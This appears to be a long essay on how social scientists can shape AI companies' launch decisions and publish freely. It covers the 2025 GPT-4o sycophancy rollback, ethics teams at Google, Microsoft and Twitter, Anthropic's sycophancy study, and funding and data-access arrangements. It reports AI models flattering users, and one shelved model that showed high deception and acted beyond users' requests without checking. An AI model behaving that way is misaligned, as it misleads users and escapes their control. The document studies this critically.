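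OpenAI has described one such contest in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains a chatbot partly by scoring its replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, then making high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and the new score seems to have weakened the score that had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and thought changes to the chatbot's memory and training data might also have contributed.

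OpenAI ran four main checks before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, how much people used it | Users liked it |
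| Hands-on testing by experienced model designers, known as a "vibe check" | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance, but hadn't made it part of the release process.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a trial of different versions of ChatGPT, users preferred the one staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily, which by then was an important measure for the product team. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

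The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both can be true, since a chat channel isn't a formal objection. A dated log of objections would have shown how clear the warning was.

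OpenAI's managers knew they were choosing between the testers' judgement and the numbers. They launched, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because flattery helps a model win such trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers' unease meant a 30% chance that the update was seriously sycophantic. A sycophantic update might win a user trial 90% of the time, and a sound one 60% of the time. After a win, the chance of sycophancy rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%. On these numbers, the good ratings should have made managers slightly more worried. Someone trained to design experiments on people would probably notice this, which is a practical reason to include such a person in the meeting.

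OpenAI's managers also had reason to ask whether an update that brought people back every day was good for them. In autumn 2024, the company's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study couldn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

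OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was too flattering and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, GG, which took about a day. GG was flattering too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

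In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. It disclosed them a few days later, on 2 May, and said it would now treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trial looked good. Previously it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

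The testers failed the test of influence in April, because OpenAI launched HH as planned despite their objection. The objection later helped change the rule, though public embarrassment was also needed. The testers were model designers, so the case is not direct evidence about social scientists. But a sociologist who had interviewed 15 users would also have brought the meeting a judgement without a number.

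### Whether the new rule has held

OpenAI did build the missing measure of sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives the company's figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

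Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Setting that goal broke no rule, but the people who apply the rule work for the company that set it.

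The plan to allow erotic conversations is a better test, because OpenAI had faced the question before. In 2020, Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends, was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated the issue in memos and on Slack, and some argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger's findings were probably part of the reason, so this is a fair example of influence by persuasion alone.

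In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He did so without telling OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. That month the company also set up an advisory council on well-being, whose members include the psychologist Tracy Dennis-Tiwary (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*). In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the feature, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. OpenAI kept working on the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which reports that the council had eight members.

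By March 2026 OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely, though it insisted the feature was still coming. Its age-detection system had been classifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the error could have let in about 12 million of them. The council had predicted such trouble, but OpenAI would have had to deal with the error rate even without a council. The advice also came late, about three months after the chief executive publicly promised the feature.

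The clearest sign that OpenAI now lets behaviour block a launch came in September 2026, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Deception was on the list of blocking concerns OpenAI drew up after the GPT-4o episode.

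Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that no private company should make such a decision alone, because rivals have a strong incentive to exploit the delay. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event. Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the cynical reading that the decision might have been a publicity stunt.

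In 2025, OpenAI promised to block a launch based on judgement even when the numbers looked good, as they did for HH. Astra's case doesn't test this harder half of the promise, because the model scored poorly on alignment tests and the numbers therefore supported the worry.

### Earlier ethics teams

Large technology companies had tried giving this job to specialist teams before ChatGPT. Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had roughly a dozen members in 2020, including the sociologist Alex Hanna. It was part of Google's research division, two levels below Jeff Dean, the head of AI. Its most lasting product was the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Google's cloud business published its first cards in 2019, and the reports that AI companies now issue with new models draw a good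 deal on the idea.

Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru called it a firing. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules on moving files, and put the remaining staff under a new manager. The model card influences how companies describe their models, but it doesn't determine whether they release them.

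Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked closer to products. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team helped product groups turn those rules into designs. One of the team's tools was a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people.

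The team also warned that an image generator planned for the Bing search engine could imitate living artists, and suggested blocking their names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns. Without a record of the plan before and after the warning, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

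Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which worked directly with product designers, to about seven people in October 2022. It closed the team in March 2023, while it was rushing OpenAI's models into its products, but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules.

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability had fewer than 20 people and worked within engineering. Its director, Rumman Chowdhury, trained as a political scientist. The team's best-known study examined the software that cropped photographs for the timeline, after users complained in September 2020 that it favoured white faces. The team found that the software favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points compared with an even split, and women over men by 8, and argued that users should decide how to crop their own pictures. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs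 in its phone app in May 2021.

This case is weaker evidence of the team's influence than it first appears, because Twitter had already promised in October 2020, before Chowdhury joined, to rely less on automatic cropping. The public complaint probably decided the matter, and the team supplied the measurement and a better argument. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and within about a week it had laid off nearly the whole team.

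None of these teams could make a product group wait, and none had protection from a reorganisation.

### What responsible-AI staff report

Interview studies suggest that these three companies were fairly typical. Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most organisations acted only after something had gone wrong, often because of press coverage, and left the work to motivated individuals who got little credit for it in performance reviews.

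For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila used about 25 interviews to study technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The researchers call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because, like founders, they had to win support for their ideas one person at a time. Companies put product launches first, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. Raising a concern was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

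The GPT-4o testers ran into the first two obstacles in a single decision. Microsoft's team ran into the third.

Wesley Deng and colleagues (2023) held interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies about fairness work that involved several professions. Where companies gave this work no time or budget, practitioners attached it to something already compulsory, such as a privacy assessment. This tactic takes little effort and is sensible for a lone social scientist, since a privacy review can already hold up a launch. Practitioners also put their concerns into numbers because engineers expected them, though some worried that this distorted the concerns.

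People who volunteer for such interviews are likely to be frustrated, and the product managers they describe don't get to reply. All three studies date from before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. The 2026 survey by Bo and colleagues barely reached industry. For the companies that matter most now, the Times investigation of OpenAI is a closer successor to these studies than any academic work described here. Some of its sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

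### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic makes the strongest public claim to have connected social research with its models. On the web page for its Societal Impacts team, the company promises to turn the team's findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and better products.

The team's findings were weakly connected to release decisions at the end of 2025. The team then had nine people, according to a Verge profile excerpted in beSpacific's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, talked about finding "inconvenient truths" and sharing them with the company's leaders and the public. The summary of *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), a Decoder with Nilay Patel podcast episode about the team, describes it as struggling to make its findings affect product development.

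In April 2026 the team published a case that anyone can follow from finding to model. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers took these steps:

1. They sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and had software pick out those in which people asked what to do in their own lives. There were 37,657, or about 6%.
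2. Another automatic classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.
3. They chose relationships as the target because far more people asked about them. Relationship questions made up 12% of the sample, so they produced roughly 1,100 of about 3,400 sycophantic conversations, or a third.
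4. They looked for the cause. Users argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, against 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but only 9% of those without.
5. They wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the same kinds of pressure. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. Anthropic used this exercise in training two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.
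6. They gave the new models the opening part of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, which makes it harder for a model to change course. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

Anthropic admits that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, since many things change between one model and the next. It could have found out by training one version without the relationship conversations, though this would have taken more computing.

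The decision can pass the test of influence even if its effect on the model remains uncertain. Anthropic already wanted less sycophancy, so the research didn't change that aim, but it determined where the training effort went. Without the count, a team might well have picked spirituality, which had the worst rate, or no subject at all. The dates leave one doubt, because conversations from March and April can hardly have guided much of the training of models released by 30 April, unless the work moved extremely fast or an earlier analysis had already identified the target.

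The case is also easy because nobody had to delay a launch or give up revenue, and the change made the product better by the company's own standards, much like the cleaner catalyst in Fisher's laboratory. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they don't know whether anyone left a partner because of what Claude said. They suggest interviewing people after receiving guidance, the part of the work that most needs a social scientist.

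In a post on X announcing the study, Anthropic (2026) called it part of "a loop we're working to close" between societal impacts and model training. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* also uses the image of a loop, for a role that combines studying how people use Claude with building tests of its behaviour. Putting both tasks in one job should help, because nobody then has to persuade another team to read the findings.

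The economists are further behind. When Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig in March 2026 to connect its economics work to model training, it did not name any change it expected. In September, its chief economist, Peter McCrory, told an audience at Harvard that the economics team wanted to find out whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, but added, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). McCrory also wants to use economics to show the company where its decisions trade public benefit against profit. These are plans, and no decision is publicly known to have changed because of them. Six months is too soon to call this tokenism, but by the end of 2027 Anthropic should be able to name a training choice that the economists changed.

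### Four ways to give findings force

An organisation can choose how much its managers have to do when social scientists object to a release. The costs in the table are estimates for an ordinary model update.

| Device | What the manager must do | Cost | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | A few hours | The manager ignores it and nobody notices |
| Written reason for overruling | Answer each objection before launch | An hour or two per objection | Stock answers |
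| Required sign-off | Get the social scientists' approval | Days if a measure exists, months if not | The signer gives in, or blocks too much |
| Seat on the deciding body | Hear and outvote a colleague | Perhaps a day a week of a senior person's time | One vote against several |

Advice works when the manager is already sympathetic. It worked in Replika's case, but the resulting policy lasted only until the chief executive changed his mind. Companies will keep using advice because it costs them almost nothing, and it is adequate for small matters such as the wording of a notice.

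Requiring managers to give written reasons for rejecting an objection would take little more effort. American law imposed such a duty on the health secretary in 1974, and Philadelphia's residents won something close to it. In the GPT-4o case, however, OpenAI's managers could already point to users liking the update, so writing down their reason might not have stopped them. The rule should also require the manager to say what the favourable evidence would have looked like if the objection were right. For HH, it would have looked much the same, and a manager who had to write that might have paused.

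Required sign-off is the strongest of these devices and the most likely to delay releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a one-week review of each would have added five weeks of delay over the year. That is tolerable for changes to a chatbot's personality. Running a new study of people for each release is not feasible, because Hackenburg and colleagues needed about seven months for their persuasion experiments. Sign-off therefore makes sense only for harms that the social scientists already know how to measure, such as sycophancy today and perhaps dependence in a year or two.

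The person who signs off on a release shouldn't report to whoever owns the launch date. A veto also makes its holder too cautious, because people will blame the signer for a harmful launch but won't notice the benefits lost when a launch is blocked. A deadline helps with this. The launch goes ahead unless the reviewers object within, say, five working days, and if they do object, only a named executive can overrule them, in writing.

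A social scientist with a seat on the deciding body joins the discussion before the others have made up their minds. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can delay a release. When OpenAI gave it that power in September 2024, its four members were a computer scientist, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. A psychologist there could have asked about well-being and dependence before managers had fixed a date. But members share responsibility for whatever the body decides, which makes it awkward to criticise a decision later. Collins's doubts about giving power to people who can't do the technical work also apply, but less strongly, because how a product affects its users is the social scientist's own subject.

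Outsiders can do part of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for resolving disputes and for a cooling-off period, which staff social scientists seldom have. A company could extend the same terms to a group that studies users.

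A small organisation should probably start by requiring written reasons for every objection and sign-off for one or two harms it can measure. The modest evidence for this consists of one well-documented failure, some press reports and complaints from people who lacked these powers. Nobody has compared companies that have such rules with companies that don't.

Social scientists can also make their objections harder to dismiss by backing them with numbers. OpenAI's testers reported a feeling that the new version was "slightly off", but the people in favor of launching it had figures. Suppose five testers had each read 100 replies from the old version and 100 from the new, in random order and without knowing which was which, and marked the flattering ones. At a minute a reply, this would have taken each of them under three and a half hours. If they had marked 12 of the old replies and 40 of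 the new, the people at the meeting would have had a measure of what "slightly off" meant before the launch.

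## Protecting research that the employer may not like

Managers who overrule a social scientist about a launch may still let the research be published. If they also block publication, nobody outside the company learns of the objection. AI companies have a strong motive to block it, because their social scientists study records that nobody else has, and the findings could bring bad publicity or new laws.

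Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies record what their users do in the course of ordinary business. These companies are therefore likely to notice harm from their products early, while most industries have to look for it. But their scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world where only oil companies had climate data and could legally keep it private.

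Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies release. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel on these reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers real conversations with chatbots. Public collections help, but Anthropic notes that they lean towards casual use, so researchers learn less from them about AI at work.

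### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's economic research once belonged to its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. When the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, the company broke up the team, as Fortune (2024) reported. The economists went to work under Aaron Chatterji, the company's new chief economist.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The story came from WIRED, whose four sources, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*, described OpenAI as more "guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings and said that at least two of the economics staff had quit. Cunningham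 now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered the complaint in an internal message that WIRED also obtained. He argued that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the results and build solutions as well as publish research, but he did not want staff to avoid hard subjects.

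This is a reasonable description of a company's duties, but a poor rule for deciding what to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies are most likely to bury a finding when they can't fix the problem without losing their profits, as happened with asbestos. A company that waits for a solution before it publishes will hold back those findings. Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI has done so, because they don't see any studies it withholds. The evidence for the complaint is one farewell message and several anonymous sources who broadly agree.

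Pamela Mishkin, who led the economics team for a time, left OpenAI in May 2026. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Mishkin had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT, but warned policymakers not to expect too much from it. A worker's conversations with a chatbot don't reveal that the employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. Mishkin said researchers could see that coming only by watching a company redesign its work.

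In June 2026 OpenAI opened its data to some outside economists through the Economic Research Exchange. Each project gets $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant (OpenAI, 2026). The researchers control the design and analysis, but they work under a non-disclosure agreement and their usage data excludes the conversations themselves. OpenAI's list of questions includes who loses work to AI, who gets no benefit from it, and whether it concentrates markets, so the company isn't steering outsiders away from unwelcome subjects.

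The weak point is publication, because researchers must share interim findings and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A reviewer could delay an unwelcome paper for months by asking for more context, since almost any paper could use some. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by the end of July, and the shortest take two to six months, so it's too early to know how its reviewers behave.

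### Meta's election studies

The best-documented attempt to give outsiders control over research inside a technology company took place at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Before the 2020 US election, Meta invited a group of academics to study how its platforms affected voters. The company kept the raw data, and its own staff ran the analyses. As safeguards, the team registered its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, the outside lead authors had the final say over the papers' conclusions, and the academics took no pay from Meta. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, watched the whole process and was free to comment on it publicly.

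In the first experiments, published in 2023, the researchers changed what thousands of consenting users saw for about three months. Some saw posts in chronological order, some saw no reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from people who shared their politics. This affected what people read but had little effect on how polarised they were. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner's observation that removing reshared posts reduced political knowledge.

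Wagner thought the work was rigorous, transparent and ethical, and found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. But in a commentary for *Science*, which he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press, he argued that the project should not be a model for later ones because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Munger agrees in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, and notes that Meta's press release used the word "independent" 18 times.

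The order of the papers was one sign of Meta's influence. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner explains that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish them first. He said this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. Even if every paper were entirely honest, the public would still hear the good news first.

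Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the statistics. In one study, leaving Facebook before the election reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 15 times in 1,000, below the usual limit of 50. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the figure to 76, so they did not count the effect as significant.

The correction was sound. If researchers test 20 separate outcomes that Facebook doesn't affect, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The case is troubling because Meta's researchers had used looser standards in papers on the platform's benefits, accepting the ordinary significance threshold of 50 in 1,000 for voter turnout and 100 in 1,000 for well-being. A safety team should set one standard for benefits and harms before it collects any data.

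Experiments in which people take a break from a platform may also miss real harm. A few weeks away won't undo years of use, and everyone else the participants know is still on the platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such a participant to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. The same objection would apply to a study that asked people to give up a chatbot for a month.

### Research that never appears

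In 2025, four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality headsets. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues summarise the allegations, Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm, and its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. That could explain the deletions, but a company can't learn whether its product harms children if it collects no data on them.

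Court filings made public in November 2025 contained a second allegation, that Meta had stopped a study called Project Mercury after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Both explanations fit the facts, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. If Meta had published the study with its flaws, other researchers could have judged it for themselves.

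A company can also mislead readers by publishing only its successes, even if it hides no harmful result. Facebook employees published a study showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. The company had probably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on a measure that failed. If a company tries 20 useless measures and publishes only the one that seems to work, readers will think it has found a remedy.

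### Anthropic's usage data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR study how people use Claude. Each chose its own questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found, however inconvenient. Stanford researchers found, for example, that people delegated work with serious consequences in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested they mostly kept such work for themselves.

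Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the company used its powers. Its reviewers removed or altered 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions, which covered 3% to 4.3% of conversations, and gave reasons each time. They also removed one question from Oxford's results because they suspected its wording had produced misleading answers. After reading the drafts, they asked the researchers to correct parts of their description of the method. Anthropic has published the data exactly as the researchers received it.

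These terms are better than OpenAI's because the list of grounds is narrower, but Wagner's phrase fits this project too. "Confidential information" could still cover a lot, and Anthropic's own Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which data to share. The company also chose partners it already knew and trusted, so nobody has seen how it would treat a hostile researcher. The sample left out developers who build on Claude and business customers, whose records are the most likely to contain signs of the job losses that Mishkin described.

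### Money from AI companies

Anthropic also pays for research that doesn't depend on its data. In June 2026 it promised $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, lists five priorities:

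- how companies bring AI into workplaces, and what difference it makes if workers help design the change
- retraining and other help for people who have to change jobs
- income support for people whom AI puts out of work for a long time
- ways to give workers a share of the gains, including taxes that could pay for them
- public spending, such as guaranteed jobs and community services

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support about 7 to 40 projects. It won't directly support projects below $1 million or accept applications from individuals. A year earlier, Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 but found that it couldn't manage many small ones. The change favours large institutions over sociologists working alone on questions the company may find awkward.

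The agenda contains no rules on conflicts of interest, who chooses the winners, whether Anthropic may read drafts, or what happens if a trial embarrasses the company. Any such rules would have to be in the separate request for proposals or in the contracts. Universities should settle these points before they apply, because they'll find it hard to bargain once they have hired staff with the money.

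The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, a co-author of Bak-Coleman's paper, criticised the offer in September in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026), whose subtitle asks what it will cost the "funding-starved social sciences". The same month the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans warned in the New York Times that public debate will suffer if the AI industry pays for social science and the National Science Foundation doesn't. Matias (2026) quotes their call to restore social science that "starts from the public interest". In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) describes their concern as the growing role of AI labs in shaping academic research.

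Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how company money can distort a field even if every researcher is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 economists each publish one paper a year on AI and jobs, and half of them find little harm. A company gives grants to 20 economists from that half, who then publish two papers a year. The field now produces 70 reassuring papers and 50 worrying ones, so the reassuring share rises from 50% to 58% without anyone changing a result. The funded economists may also win the better posts.

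A company can also fund sound research that draws attention away from its product. Coca-Cola has paid for studies of how sitting still contributes to obesity. Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that a grant can similarly affect which questions people ask in philosophy, even though it can't make a sound argument unsound.

Anthropic's fund fits this worry only in part. Its priorities concern how society should adapt to AI, not whether companies should release such systems more slowly, and many of the ideas come from Anthropic's own policy proposals. But the agenda openly assumes that AI may put many people out of work, and it invites studies of taxes on computing power and corporate profits, which Anthropic would have to pay. Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered O'Connor directly. When Anthropic launched the earlier programme in 2025, Sarah Heck, its head of policy programs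 and partnerships, said the company wanted more people to study AI's economic effects, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*.

The prospect of a job may affect researchers as much as a grant does. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a large technology company, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. Casper would still accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party. An independent body that chose the projects would reduce bias in who gets funded, though the company could stop funding that body.

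A smaller scheme avoids some of these problems. Anthropic is offering $5 million for tests of how AI models affect users' well-being, and recipients must publish their tests for any developer to use. Anyone with access to Claude can then run them, even if Anthropic dislikes the score.

### Working for a government

A social scientist who doesn't want to depend on a company can work for a government institute. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its budget doesn't depend on product launches. It can collect its own data from people, as it did for the study of political persuasion. That study reported an unflattering result about GPT-4o by name, and OpenAI had no power to stop it.

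No British law requires companies to let the institute test their unreleased models, so it relies on their goodwill for access and has a reason not to embarrass them. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours, but it later published tests that named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also can't order a company to hand over records of how people use a chatbot.

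Governments also choose which subjects their researchers study. When ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a sociologist who studied discrimination by AI systems would have had to do that work elsewhere.

Government researchers also face less visible limits. Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Boundaries* that such researchers generally avoid speculative or polarising claims because their evidence has to survive public scrutiny. For example, they would start from an agreed goal, such as protecting teenagers' mental health, rather than ask whether screen time is bad. Two of the paper's authors work for a Danish government agency, so they know these habits first-hand.

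### Choosing the terms

| Arrangement | Who picks the topic? | Who holds the data? | Who can stop publication? | Who can end the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company economist | Managers | The company | The company | The company |
| Meta's election studies | Academics and Meta together | Meta | Outside authors decided, within privacy and legal limits | Universities, though Meta could end access |
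| OpenAI's Exchange | Researchers, from OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI | OpenAI can hold up a paper in review | Universities, though OpenAI controls the grant |
| Anthropic's usage data | Researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic, on four grounds | The researchers' own institutions |
| Anthropic's $200 million fund | Researchers, mostly within five priorities | Mostly the researchers | Depends on the contract | The researchers' own institutions |
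| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The institute for its own experiments, companies for usage records | The government | The government |

An organisation that wants credible findings about its product should let people it doesn't employ do at least some of the research. When the genome project's leaders quarrelled with their ethics advisers in 1996, the advisers lost their role while outside scholars kept their grants. Meta's and Anthropic's projects suggest that outsiders can work with a company's private data without exposing users. The evidence is thin, because both companies chose their partners and volunteered for the scrutiny.

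Staff social scientists need written protection too. A company could adopt Anthropic's four grounds for its own employees, define "confidential information" so that it excludes findings about harm, and give reviewers 30 days, after which the author may publish. It should also add each study to a public list on the day the study starts, so that outsiders can notice if one disappears. The list need only include each study's question and method.

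Some social scientists can risk losing their jobs more easily than others. Three economists whom Anthropic and Google hired in 2026, Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alexander Imas, are on leave from their universities and can go back. A psychologist two years out of graduate school has no such post, and may also hold company shares. Until 2024, some people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it. Before accepting an offer, a social scientist should check for such a clause and ask for a guarantee of several months' pay if the company dismisses them during a dispute over publication.

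## How many to hire, at what level and in which teams

Good contract terms help social scientists who have already fallen out with an employer. Staffing choices, such as how many colleagues share their training, which team they sit in and who decides on their promotion, probably matter more often. Nobody has compared these choices across AI safety teams, so the nearest evidence comes from university research projects and studies of small minorities in workplaces.

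### What mixed teams gain and lose

Distance between colleagues seems to do more harm than differences in their training. Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, studied 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with leaders from many disciplines reported as many good results as those with leaders from fewer. Projects with leaders at more universities had worse coordination and reported fewer good results, though meeting in person reduced the damage somewhat.

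Cummings and Kiesler (2007) then looked at 491 projects in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, and found that projects did better when investigators divided up responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. The project leaders judged their own results, and the gap between two universities is much wider than the gap between two floors of an office. Still, the findings give a manager reason to seat psychologists beside the engineers they work with and to write down who is responsible for what.

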